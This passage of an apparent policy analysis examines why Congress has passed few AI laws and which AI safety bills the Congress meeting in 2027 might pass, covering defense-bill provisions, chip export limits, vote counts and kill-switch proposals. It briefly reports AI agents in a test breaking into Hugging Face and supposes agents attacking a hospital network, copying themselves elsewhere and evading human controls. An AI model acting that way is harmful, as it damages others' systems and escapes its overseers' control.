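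Section 1513 has more force because it works through contracts. Only companies that want to sell AI to the Pentagon will have to meet the security standards. The standards may still affect consumer products, because a developer that has built secure storage for a model's weights to keep a military customer has little reason to keep a second, weaker system for the same model. Congress can therefore set security requirements for some frontier developers without passing a law on frontier models, though a company that finds the standards too costly can give up the contract. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, counts these contract requirements, the steering committee and the assessment team among the act's most important AI provisions.

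The previous year's defense act had written the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law. Section 6601, which has also become law, builds on that by having the center write voluntary guidance on preventing theft. Romney's earlier bill would have addressed the same danger with binding standards, but it has not been enacted.

Members tried to put more AI provisions in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. A House subcommittee's draft included a program for reporting incidents and weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Senators tried to add something more unusual, an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption might let AI companies agree on safety measures, or even on slowing down, without fear of a lawsuit,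 but it might also help them make agreements that benefit only themselves.

### Chips for China

Members of both parties have also tried to use the defense bill to limit sales of AI chips to China. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required companies seeking a license to export advanced chips to certain countries to certify that American buyers came first. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 that October. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then lobbied against the measure with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of the final bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

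Supporters tried again in 2026 with three bills. The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would bar companies for at least 18 months from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment and would affect the Dutch company ASML.

In July, House members moved to put all three into the defense bill. China's government called the chip limits a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed the defense bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, with nearly all Democrats opposed.

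That roll call does not show where members stood on chips. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats voted no because they objected to Trump's war in Iran, and that Democratic senators had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Votes on a must-pass bill can hide both support for and opposition to its smaller provisions.

By late September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, and Elizabeth Warren was publicly attacking Nvidia's influence, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026). This time the companies had less success. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to senators in early December, and members of both parties pressed him on whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. Prosecutors are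 investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products, was involved in smuggling them, which Megaspeed denies.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the bills that week, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. His approval, given before he led the public hearing with Huang, allowed negotiators to include them in the defense bill. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its negotiated text. The Business Times reported the next day that all three measures were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of December 9 the measures were not yet law.

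The measures affect catastrophic risk only indirectly. Chinese developers would find it harder to train frontier models without the best chips, but an American company could build a dangerous model as easily as before.

### Do AI bills fail more often than others?

The Congressional Research Service counted at least 75 bills in the 2021–2022 Congress that focused on AI or had provisions about it. Six of them (8%) became law. Members of the next Congress had introduced at least 40 more by June 2023, and none had yet passed.

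According to LegiScan's totals, 1.4% of measures of all kinds became law in the 2023–2024 Congress, and 0.6% in the current one up to June 2026. AI bills did several times better, but the comparison overstates their success because it uses different Congresses and because the 75 include any bill with a section on AI, such as a defense bill that was always likely to pass. Nearly half of the AI laws that the research service has counted since 2017 were parts of defense or spending bills. If the same was true of these six, about three were laws in their own right, which is still 4% of the remaining 72 bills.

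Counting bills can also make Congress look less active than it is. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law as part of the defense act, the standalone bill will still expire in January and be counted as a failure.

The pattern is different for bills aimed at companies. A list by the law firm Steptoe, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), covers selected bills up to February 2026. It has 17 entries under "Restrictions on Developers," including the GUARD Act and Hawley and Durbin's liability bill, and neither chamber had passed any of them as a separate bill. (A few would actually loosen the rules.) The bills on the list that had passed one chamber asked less of AI developers:

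- The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them.
- The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which the House passed in November 2025, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security assess each year how terrorists might use AI.
- Two bills that the House passed in January 2026 would help small businesses learn to use AI.
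- The Consumer Safety Technology Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would test the use of AI in finding unsafe products.

The terrorism bill does touch catastrophic misuse, but like the Pentagon's steering committee it would only produce reports.

None of the 17 bills has become law so far, which is what one would expect of 17 ordinary bills. If each had the average 1.4% chance of becoming law, and their chances were independent, there would be a 79% chance that none of them passed. But members introduce many bills without expecting them to advance, and a bill led by senior members of both parties should do better than those. A fair test would compare these bills with others that had similar sponsors, such as bipartisan bills on drug prices or privacy.

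Having sponsors from both parties helps a bill less than it seems. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most laws still pass with substantial support from both parties, despite decades of growing polarization, and that majorities rarely get their way by outvoting the other side. If many failed bills also have bipartisan support, something else must separate them from the bills that become law.

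### Is it mostly talk?

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress behave as if they want above all to be reelected. One way to win votes is to make public statements that voters will like, which he called position taking. Members get credit for the statement itself, so whether it leads to action matters much less.

Sanders's declaration of a national emergency fits this description. It had no legal force, it came a month before his bill was due to expire, and the bill had no other Senate sponsor. Sanders may still believe what he says, and he may hope that speeches will change what other senators think is possible. Romney's bill also partly fits, because he introduced it when it could no longer pass.

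But position taking can't explain the work of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They spent months on a compromise that industry, labor and safety groups all disliked, and Trahan's critics ran advertisements in her state. A member who wanted only approval would have written a simpler bill and left state laws alone. Cruz and Klobuchar also kept working for the Take It Down Act after the Senate had passed it unopposed and they had received all the credit they could get for that vote.

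### Leaders, committees and presidents

The two attempts to pass the Take It Down Act suggest that a bill's passage can depend on whether floor leaders schedule a vote. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the first time, but the House never voted on it. A few months later, on the second attempt, 409 representatives voted for it. Speaker Johnson probably had more reason to schedule a vote by then because the president and the first lady wanted the bill. Republicans controlled the House both times, and several hundred members are unlikely to have changed their minds about sexual deepfakes.

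Congressional leaders are much better at stopping bills than at passing them. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use the budget bill to keep states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. They tried again with the defense bill that autumn and failed. Control of the floor therefore explains why a popular bill can die, but not why measures that leaders favor can also fail.

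Overlapping committee jurisdiction is another obstacle. More than two dozen congressional committees have some claim to jurisdiction over AI, according to the Federal Bar Association, and at least eight held hearings on it within six months. Senators who wanted to put the chip measures in the defense bill had to wait for Tim Scott, because his committee oversees export controls, even though the Armed Services Committee was writing the bill.

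Competition between committees does not explain what happened to the Senate's main bills on frontier models. Romney's bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and Sanders's ban all went to the Commerce Committee, so its chair could schedule a markup without any other committee giving up jurisdiction. Competition between committees did not hold up the GUARD Act either. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, and it then waited for a floor vote.

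The threat of a veto fits the events of September 2026 better. Republicans had little reason then to anger Trump over a safety bill he would probably not sign. Separately, Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voter identification bill, which Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass.

An unfriendly president is a serious obstacle, but that doesn't fully explain the lack of a law, because Congress passed none on frontier models under Joe Biden either. Biden had used an executive order to make the largest developers report to the government, so he was unlikely to veto a bill that did the same. His party ran the Senate, and Schumer had made AI a priority. The Republican House might have stopped a bill, but the Senate never sent it one.

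### Lobbying and state laws

The removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 is the clearest success for a company's lobbyists in this record. The Senate had passed the measure as part of a larger bill, and Nvidia got it removed without having to win a public vote. It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because the White House also opposed the measure, and negotiators might have dropped it just to satisfy the president.

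In 2026 Nvidia and AMD lobbied against stricter limits, and by December 9 they had lost, unless the bill itself failed. Senators had begun asking publicly whether Nvidia had obeyed the existing rules, which made it harder for anyone to be seen helping the company. Industry also lobbied hard against the GUARD Act and won no votes in committee. Lobbying seems to work best where nobody has to vote, such as in negotiations over a defense bill or a leader's decision about the calendar.

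Disagreement over state laws explains some failures but not others. It split supporters of the June House draft and was one of the problems in the Senate talks that September. But Romney's bill and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill did not mention state law, and neither got a committee vote. That omission may have been why they failed, since it gave companies and many Republicans no reason to accept federal duties. If so, a sponsor loses some votes by preempting state laws and others by leaving preemption out.

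### Does Congress need a crisis?

Congress often acts on a danger only after something has gone wrong. The chip measures had been under discussion for months when Huang testified, and within about a week they were in the final text of a bill that Congress expected to pass. The crisis was a smuggling and espionage scandal involving Nvidia's conduct, not anything an AI system had done.

The July break-in at Hugging Face matched the warnings about AI much more closely, but it has not yet led to a law. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, asked for a committee markup in September and for new language on keeping AI systems contained, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill stayed in committee.

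The state of the legislation probably made the difference. By the time Huang testified in public, members had three finished bills, a defense bill that was about to leave negotiations, and the approval they needed from the chairman. After the break-in, many natural supporters of the House bill opposed its treatment of state laws, and senators did not yet have a text they were willing to publish. The political scientist John Kingdon called a moment like Huang's testimony a policy window. He argued that a problem that has caught people's attention leads to a law only if a proposal is ready and the politics are favorable at the same time.

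It is also too early to conclude that the theory failed in the case of the break-in, because less than five months had passed by early December. And some measures did not need a crisis to pass, such as the provision for a steering committee on advanced AI, which became law seven months before the break-in with hardly any public attention.

### What the enacted measures have in common

An identifiable victim helped the Take It Down Act, because a representative who opposed it would have had to explain that vote to someone whose picture was online. But nobody was the victim of the problems that the defense provisions address. A must-pass bill carried those provisions, while the Take It Down Act passed by itself. (The defense bill released in December 2026 also contains a water projects act and a forestry act, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense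 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which gives some idea of how much it can carry.)

Both kinds of law have narrow remedies. One punishes a specific act and requires websites to remove a specific kind of image, and the other mostly gives instructions to the Pentagon. The chip measures would be an exception if they passed, because they would ban some very valuable sales by well-known companies. A narrow remedy isn't enough to get a bill passed. The DEFIANCE Act has a narrow remedy, obvious victims and the support of a Senate majority, but the House has not yet passed it, according to Steptoe's list.

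The number of approvals a bill needs may matter more than any of these features. Suppose a bill needs the approval of a Senate committee chair, the majority leader, 60 senators, a House committee chair, the speaker and the president. If each of the six approvals has a 50% chance and is independent of the others, the bill has a one in 64 chance of becoming law. About one in 70 bills became law in the 2023–2024 Congress, though the similarity is a coincidence. Real decisions are also not independent, since a speaker who expects a veto is less likely to schedule a vote. Still, the example shows how nearly all bills can fail even without determined opponents.

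It also explains why sponsors like the defense bill. Its managers have to find floor time, 60 votes and a presidential signature anyway. If a provision then needs approval only from the two committee chairs and the negotiators, its chances in this example rise to one in eight. But any one of those people can quietly remove it, as happened to the GAIN AI Act.

This also helps explain why different obstacles stopped different bills. The free speech groups that criticized the Take It Down Act did not chair a committee, run a chamber or have the president's support. Nvidia had his support in 2025, and it won. In 2026 the chip measures moved once Tim Scott agreed to them. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill needed the support of Cruz, Thune, Johnson and Trump, and in September 2026 none of them backed it.

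## What could the Congress that meets in January 2027 pass?

The new Congress has a reasonable chance of passing a law that makes AI developers report dangerous incidents and disclose how they manage risks. A law requiring independent tests of frontier models would be harder to pass, but possible. In the Senate, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on either bill. President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take eleven Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. No Republican senator has sponsored a pause or a ban.

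### The arithmetic

Democrats will hold 54 Senate seats in January, nine more than before the election. Two independents, Bernie Sanders and Angus King, caucus with them, giving them a 56–44 majority. In the House, Democrats won 260 of the 435 seats and Republicans won 173. The other two, both in Louisiana, were still undecided in early December, pending runoffs.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
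| Democrats and allied independents | 56 | At least 260 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 51 | 218 |
| Votes needed for cloture | 60, so 4 Republicans | No such vote |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 67, so 11 Republicans | 290, so 30 Republicans |

These figures assume that all members vote and that no Democrat defects. If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, 28 House Republicans would be enough for an override. An override is harder in the Senate because it takes a quarter of the Republicans there, compared with about one in six in the House.

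Passing an ordinary bill in the House should be much easier than it was in 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, will largely control which bills get a vote, and he could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without any Republican votes.

In the Senate, a bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) says John Fetterman of Pennsylvania might leave the party but will probably stay. Without his vote, Democrats would need five Republicans for cloture and twelve to override a veto. Some new Democratic senators also come from states that usually elect Republicans, such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, and may not want to vote for strict rules on business.

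Democrats could abolish the legislative filibuster with a simple majority. That would do little for AI safety while Trump is president, because he could veto whatever passed.

### Which Republicans might vote yes?

Ten Republican senators have taken a position that makes them plausible votes for at least one kind of AI safety bill.

| Senator | What they have done | Likeliest kind of bill |
|---|---|---|
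| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Sponsored mandatory testing and several liability bills | Testing, liability |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Cosponsored Hawley's testing bill; drafted a duty of care | Testing, liability |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Cosponsored Mitt Romney's bill | Testing, with power to block a model |
| Katie Britt, Alabama | Sponsored the September 2026 disclosure bill | Disclosure |
| James Lankford, Oklahoma | Sponsored the same bill | Disclosure |
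| John Kennedy, Louisiana | Announced a "kill switch" bill | Shutdown controls |
| John Thune, South Dakota | Negotiated over a duty of care | Duty of care that overrides some state laws |
| Ted Cruz, Texas | Negotiated over the same draft | The same |
| Ashley Moody, Florida | Asked witnesses how to legislate on incident reporting | Incident reporting |
| John Curtis, Utah | Asked for prompt hearings with AI executives | Unclear |

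Blackburn campaigned for governor of Tennessee in 2026, so another Republican may soon hold her seat.

The votes of Britt, Lankford, Hawley and Moran would be enough to end debate on a disclosure bill if every Democrat supported it. Britt and Lankford have already sponsored one, and Hawley and Moran have sponsored bills that would require more of developers. But their past sponsorship doesn't guarantee their votes. Hawley might find disclosure too weak, and Moran signed on to Romney's bill two years ago, before his party's president called the danger a hoax.

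Even with all ten, supporters would be one vote short of overriding a veto. Todd Young of Indiana, who helped run Schumer's forums, might be the next senator to ask. Democrats would also need Thune and Cruz to defy Trump on a final vote, which neither has done on AI.

Some possible partners will not be in the new Congress. Susan Collins, who cosponsored the amendment protecting state AI laws, lost her seat in Maine. Thom Tillis, who wanted Congress to write some of the industry's own rules into law, is retiring.

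In the House, a total of six Republicans led or co-led the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, the Lieu-Moran bill and a bill on voluntary guidelines. That is at most a fifth of the Republicans needed to override a veto.

### Schumer, Van Hollen and Hickenlooper's letter

The Democrats' choice of a Senate leader became partly an argument about AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, who had led the party in the Senate for a decade. A week later, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men asking for their plans.

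The letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) describes the next two years as an "audition" for Democrats before the presidential election. Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to have a plan on the first day that would:

- support outside organizations that evaluate AI models
- reduce the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons
- set clear rules for holding AI companies accountable

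He also asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and creating a select committee on AI, though he was less definite about these ideas. The letter also mentions promoting competition and open-source AI, which is hard to combine with strict control.

Van Hollen replied with a three-step plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Senate would first pass bipartisan AI bills on safety, affordability and national security. It would also set up a bipartisan AI committee with the House and give existing committees a stronger role in overseeing the industry. His bills would require independent evaluations of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. He also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls.

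He also suggested bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. That would help with the lack of expertise that Romney complained about in 2023, but the office would need money and time to hire people.

Van Hollen said at a press conference that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the "rushing stream" of AI risks. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the Democrats who would chair committees, and that the party would "hit the ground running" in January. The promised bill would protect national security, workers and consumers "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation." That description is general enough to fit almost any AI bill, as well as the roadmap that Schumer's working group published in 2024.

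Schumer won on December 1. Senators voted by secret ballot, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Before the meeting, more than 15 had publicly backed Schumer and six had backed Van Hollen. The six were Sanders, Elissa Slotkin, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, and three newly elected senators, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota and Troy Jackson of Maine.

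The result is weak evidence of what Democrats think of AI regulation. The two candidates agreed on most issues, and senators were also weighing Schumer's age, his campaign strategy and their own chances of promotion. But three of the Democratic caucus's strongest critics of the AI industry, Sanders, Slotkin and El-Sayed, backed Van Hollen. Schumer will need their votes, and ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported that he and Van Hollen said afterwards they were ready to work together.

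### Does Congress need a new AI committee?

Because so many committees can claim jurisdiction over AI, several Democrats want a single body to take charge of it. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, nearly two months before Hickenlooper did (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

Slotkin wants a joint committee of House and Senate members. In a December post, Slotkin (2026) called it "the first step" and said it should have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry, as Congress arranged for nuclear energy in the 1940s. No committee can pass a law by itself, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber, could send the same bill to both the House and the Senate. Most joint committees can only study a subject and hold hearings.

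An AI committee with that power would reduce the number of approvals a bill needs. An AI bill now usually needs the support of one committee chair in the Senate and at least one in the House, and the two chambers then have to settle their differences. A joint committee could settle many of those differences before either chamber voted. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it.

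The atomic energy committee is also a warning, because it became a strong promoter of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977. A small group of members who spend years with the same companies may come to share their views. AI companies also have far more money for campaigns than the nuclear industry had in 1946.

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress calls for such a committee mainly because it considers the danger of automated AI research too urgent to wait for the usual process. But setting up a committee also takes time. Leaders have to agree on its powers, choose its members and hire staff, and it may need months before it can write a bill.

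The leaders of the existing committees have reason to object to a powerful new one. Maria Cantwell, who has already published her own framework, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which received all the main Senate bills on frontier models. A new committee could take the subject from her just as she gained control of it. Cruz, who will lose the chair, would also lose influence if the committee's Republicans no longer handled AI. Sanders, who supported Van Hollen, is in line to chair the labor and health committee and might have to share his inquiries into AI and jobs with the new committee.

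Their case rests on expertise as well as jurisdiction. Existing committees already have staff who know the law on trade, product safety or weapons, and a new committee's staff would have to learn it. Hickenlooper tried to meet this concern by suggesting a select committee that would complement the others. A committee limited to that role could hold hearings and publish reports, but Cantwell would still decide which AI bills moved. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were still debating the fastest way to establish guardrails.

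Trump could not veto a committee created by a resolution that both chambers pass. But senators could filibuster the resolution, so Democrats would probably need four Republican votes, as they would for a bill. If they can find four Republicans who will vote for testing, they may not need the committee first.

Zoë Baird (2026) would start with a commission of people from inside and outside government. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, she cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. She thinks a commission could build agreement quickly, and she also wants some steps taken right away, including independent reviewers working inside AI companies.

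The September 11 commission is a mixed precedent. Congress created it in November 2002, it reported in July 2004, and Congress passed the main law based on its work that December. If an AI commission moved at the same speed, the resulting law would pass in early 2029, after this Congress had ended and Trump had left office. That timing might suit Democrats who expect to win the presidency, but it would be too slow for a danger that Baird herself calls urgent.

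### The bipartisan proposals in the House

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lori Trahan summarized her revised FRONTIER Act the same day. Only six weeks remained in the old Congress, so both were in effect proposals for the new one.

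An outline goes further than a public statement but falls short of a sponsored bill, because members cannot vote on it. The SAFE AI Act's prospects will probably depend on the questions that divided supporters of earlier bills, such as who tests a model, what happens after a bad result, and whether states can set stricter rules. Jeffries will also have to decide whether to combine it with Trahan's bill. If supporters of each proposal insist on their own text, they could split the votes of members who would have accepted either.

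The bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require a kill switch in AI systems, is easier to explain to voters. If an agent that a company runs on its own servers started attacking a hospital's network, an employee could use the switch to stop every copy of the agent and cut off its access to other computers.

A kill switch only works if somebody notices the problem in time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an OpenAI test, which OpenAI could presumably have ended at any point. A kill switch law would do more good if it also required companies to monitor their agents. It would do little about an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computer, or a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

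Those limits may help the bill politically, because a company that hosts its own models would not have to delay a release or hand its weights to the government. Kennedy has taken up the idea in the Senate, and in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, likely voters strongly favored an off switch.

Moran and Beyer are also founding the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. According to Newsweek, it would be the first congressional caucus devoted specifically to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor, but this one could help its founders find cosponsors and give Republicans a way to work on AI safety without signing on to a particular bill.

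### From testing to a ban

The table gives rough estimates of each proposal's chances, based on who has sponsored or voted for similar measures.

| Proposal | Four Republican senators? | Trump's signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children from chatbots | Very likely | Likely |
| Incident reporting and disclosure | Likely | Uncertain |
| Kill switch | Possible | Uncertain |
| Mandatory independent testing | Possible | Unlikely, unless the bill also overrides state laws |
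| Liability for developers | Possible but difficult | Unlikely |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Pause on frontier development | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Ban on superintelligence | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The GUARD Act has the broadest support of any measure, but it doesn't deal with catastrophic risk. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0, and because Republicans had a majority on the committee, at least twelve of them voted for it. That is one more Republican than the new Senate would need to override a veto, although some of the twelve have left or are leaving. Trump has accepted state laws that protect children from AI, and he signed the Take It Down Act.

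**Testing and reporting.** Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert who spoke to Newsweek, sees bipartisan support for required independent testing and for public reports on companies' safety plans and incidents. Reporting is easier to pass because it doesn't require companies to get permission to release a model. Mandatory testing raises the question of what officials can do when a model fails. A bill that only produces a report, like Hawley's, would be easier for Republicans to accept than one that lets the government block a release, but it would give safety groups much less of what they want.

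**Liability.** O'Connor thinks Congress may rely on existing kinds of law, such as product liability, rather than create a new system. Liability has some appeal for conservatives because it needs no new agency, and Hawley has sponsored several bills on it. But he has found few Republican allies, and Dick Durbin, the Democrat who wrote one of those bills with him, is retiring. Many Republicans have spent years trying to limit lawsuits against business. A liability law confined to chatbots that harm children would be more likely to pass than one covering every frontier model.

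Support for a ban on recursive self-improvement has grown among Democrats. Greg Casar called for one in early November, and within three weeks Hickenlooper had asked colleagues to consider it and Van Hollen had put it in his plan. Casar hopes to attract Republicans, but none has publicly signed on. Sponsors also still have to define what the ban would cover.

**A pause or a ban.** In the Senate, Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Slotkin have called for a pause on advanced AI, and El-Sayed has backed similar proposals. Those four votes are far short of the 60 needed. Slotkin told Popli that she wants an immediate pause. She spoke days after Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress had drawn attention to the AI race with China, and that timing could help her. Her proposed halt to chip sales might win Republican votes, but her proposed halt to AI development probably would not. O'Connor was unsure whether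 the government could legally impose an industry-wide pause. That is a serious doubt about a president acting alone, but Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, so Slotkin's larger problem is finding the votes.

Support for one proposal can also affect votes on another. A senator who supports a ban might vote for a testing bill as a first step, or might reject it as an excuse to let development continue. If five Democrats rejected a testing bill as too weak, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes, and the changes needed to win them might lose more Democrats.

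### Would the veto force a light approach?

The libertarian Cato Institute thinks Trump's veto gives Congress a good reason to write modest rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that their bills have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. On this view, the only rules likely to become law are ones that address the main concerns and leave companies free to innovate.

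Democrats would need eleven Republicans to override a Trump veto, and the ten Republicans in the table would agree on very little. Trump is much more likely to sign a disclosure law than a bill that lets the federal government block AI models.

But Democrats could pass nothing instead of a light law that avoids a veto. States would then keep writing their own rules, which is what much of the industry most wants to stop. Companies may therefore want a federal law more than Democrats do, and could press Trump to accept real safety duties in exchange for an override of state laws. Democrats who expect to win the White House in 2028 could also wait. However, Hickenlooper's talk of an audition suggests that Democrats may be tempted to accept a weak bill to show voters a result.

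Public pressure might also move Trump. He called the danger from AI a hoax on September 14, but two weeks later he hosted AI executives at the White House to sign a safety accord. His administration had already intervened in June, when it forced a model off the market. Most Republican voters told Gallup they would accept slower development to keep safety rules. Another break-in, especially one that hurt people, could make a veto hard to defend.

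Trump has given way to Congress before. In 2017 he signed sanctions on Russia that he called seriously flawed, after the Senate passed them 98 to 2 and the House 419 to 3. A veto would have been pointless, because both chambers had far more than the two-thirds needed to override it. Supporters of AI testing might also get his signature if they passed a bill with veto-proof majorities.

There are good reasons to doubt this will happen. Trump cannot run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than a senator does, and few voters choose a candidate because of AI. The accord he offered in September was voluntary. He may also hear more from investors. According to Smith, technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and a president who opposes regulation could cite that loss as a reason not to sign anything.

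Pressure is more likely to work on Republican senators first. Six of the ten in the table (Britt, Kennedy, Lankford, Moody, Moran and Thune) hold seats up for election in 2028, and some of them may no longer feel safe after Democrats won in Kansas and Texas. If enough Republican senators supported a bill, Trump would have to sign it or risk a public defeat.

Sponsors could also attach safety rules to the next defense bill. Trump could veto that too, but Republicans would then have to choose between backing him and passing the military's budget. When he vetoed the defense bill in 2020, enough of them voted against him for Congress to override the veto.

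### What Congress can do without Trump

Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas without the president's signature as soon as they take over the committees. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers say they plan, including ones into AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department.

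Committees could use their investigative power on AI safety as well as chip sales. They could demand the safety audits that six companies promised under the White House accord, which does not require the companies to publish the audits. They could also compel testimony from executives such as Sam Altman, who declined Hawley's invitation in September. If the audits showed that companies had ignored serious warnings, sponsors of a testing bill would have evidence to show undecided Republicans, while proof that companies had fixed problems promptly would strengthen Trump's case for leaving the accord voluntary.
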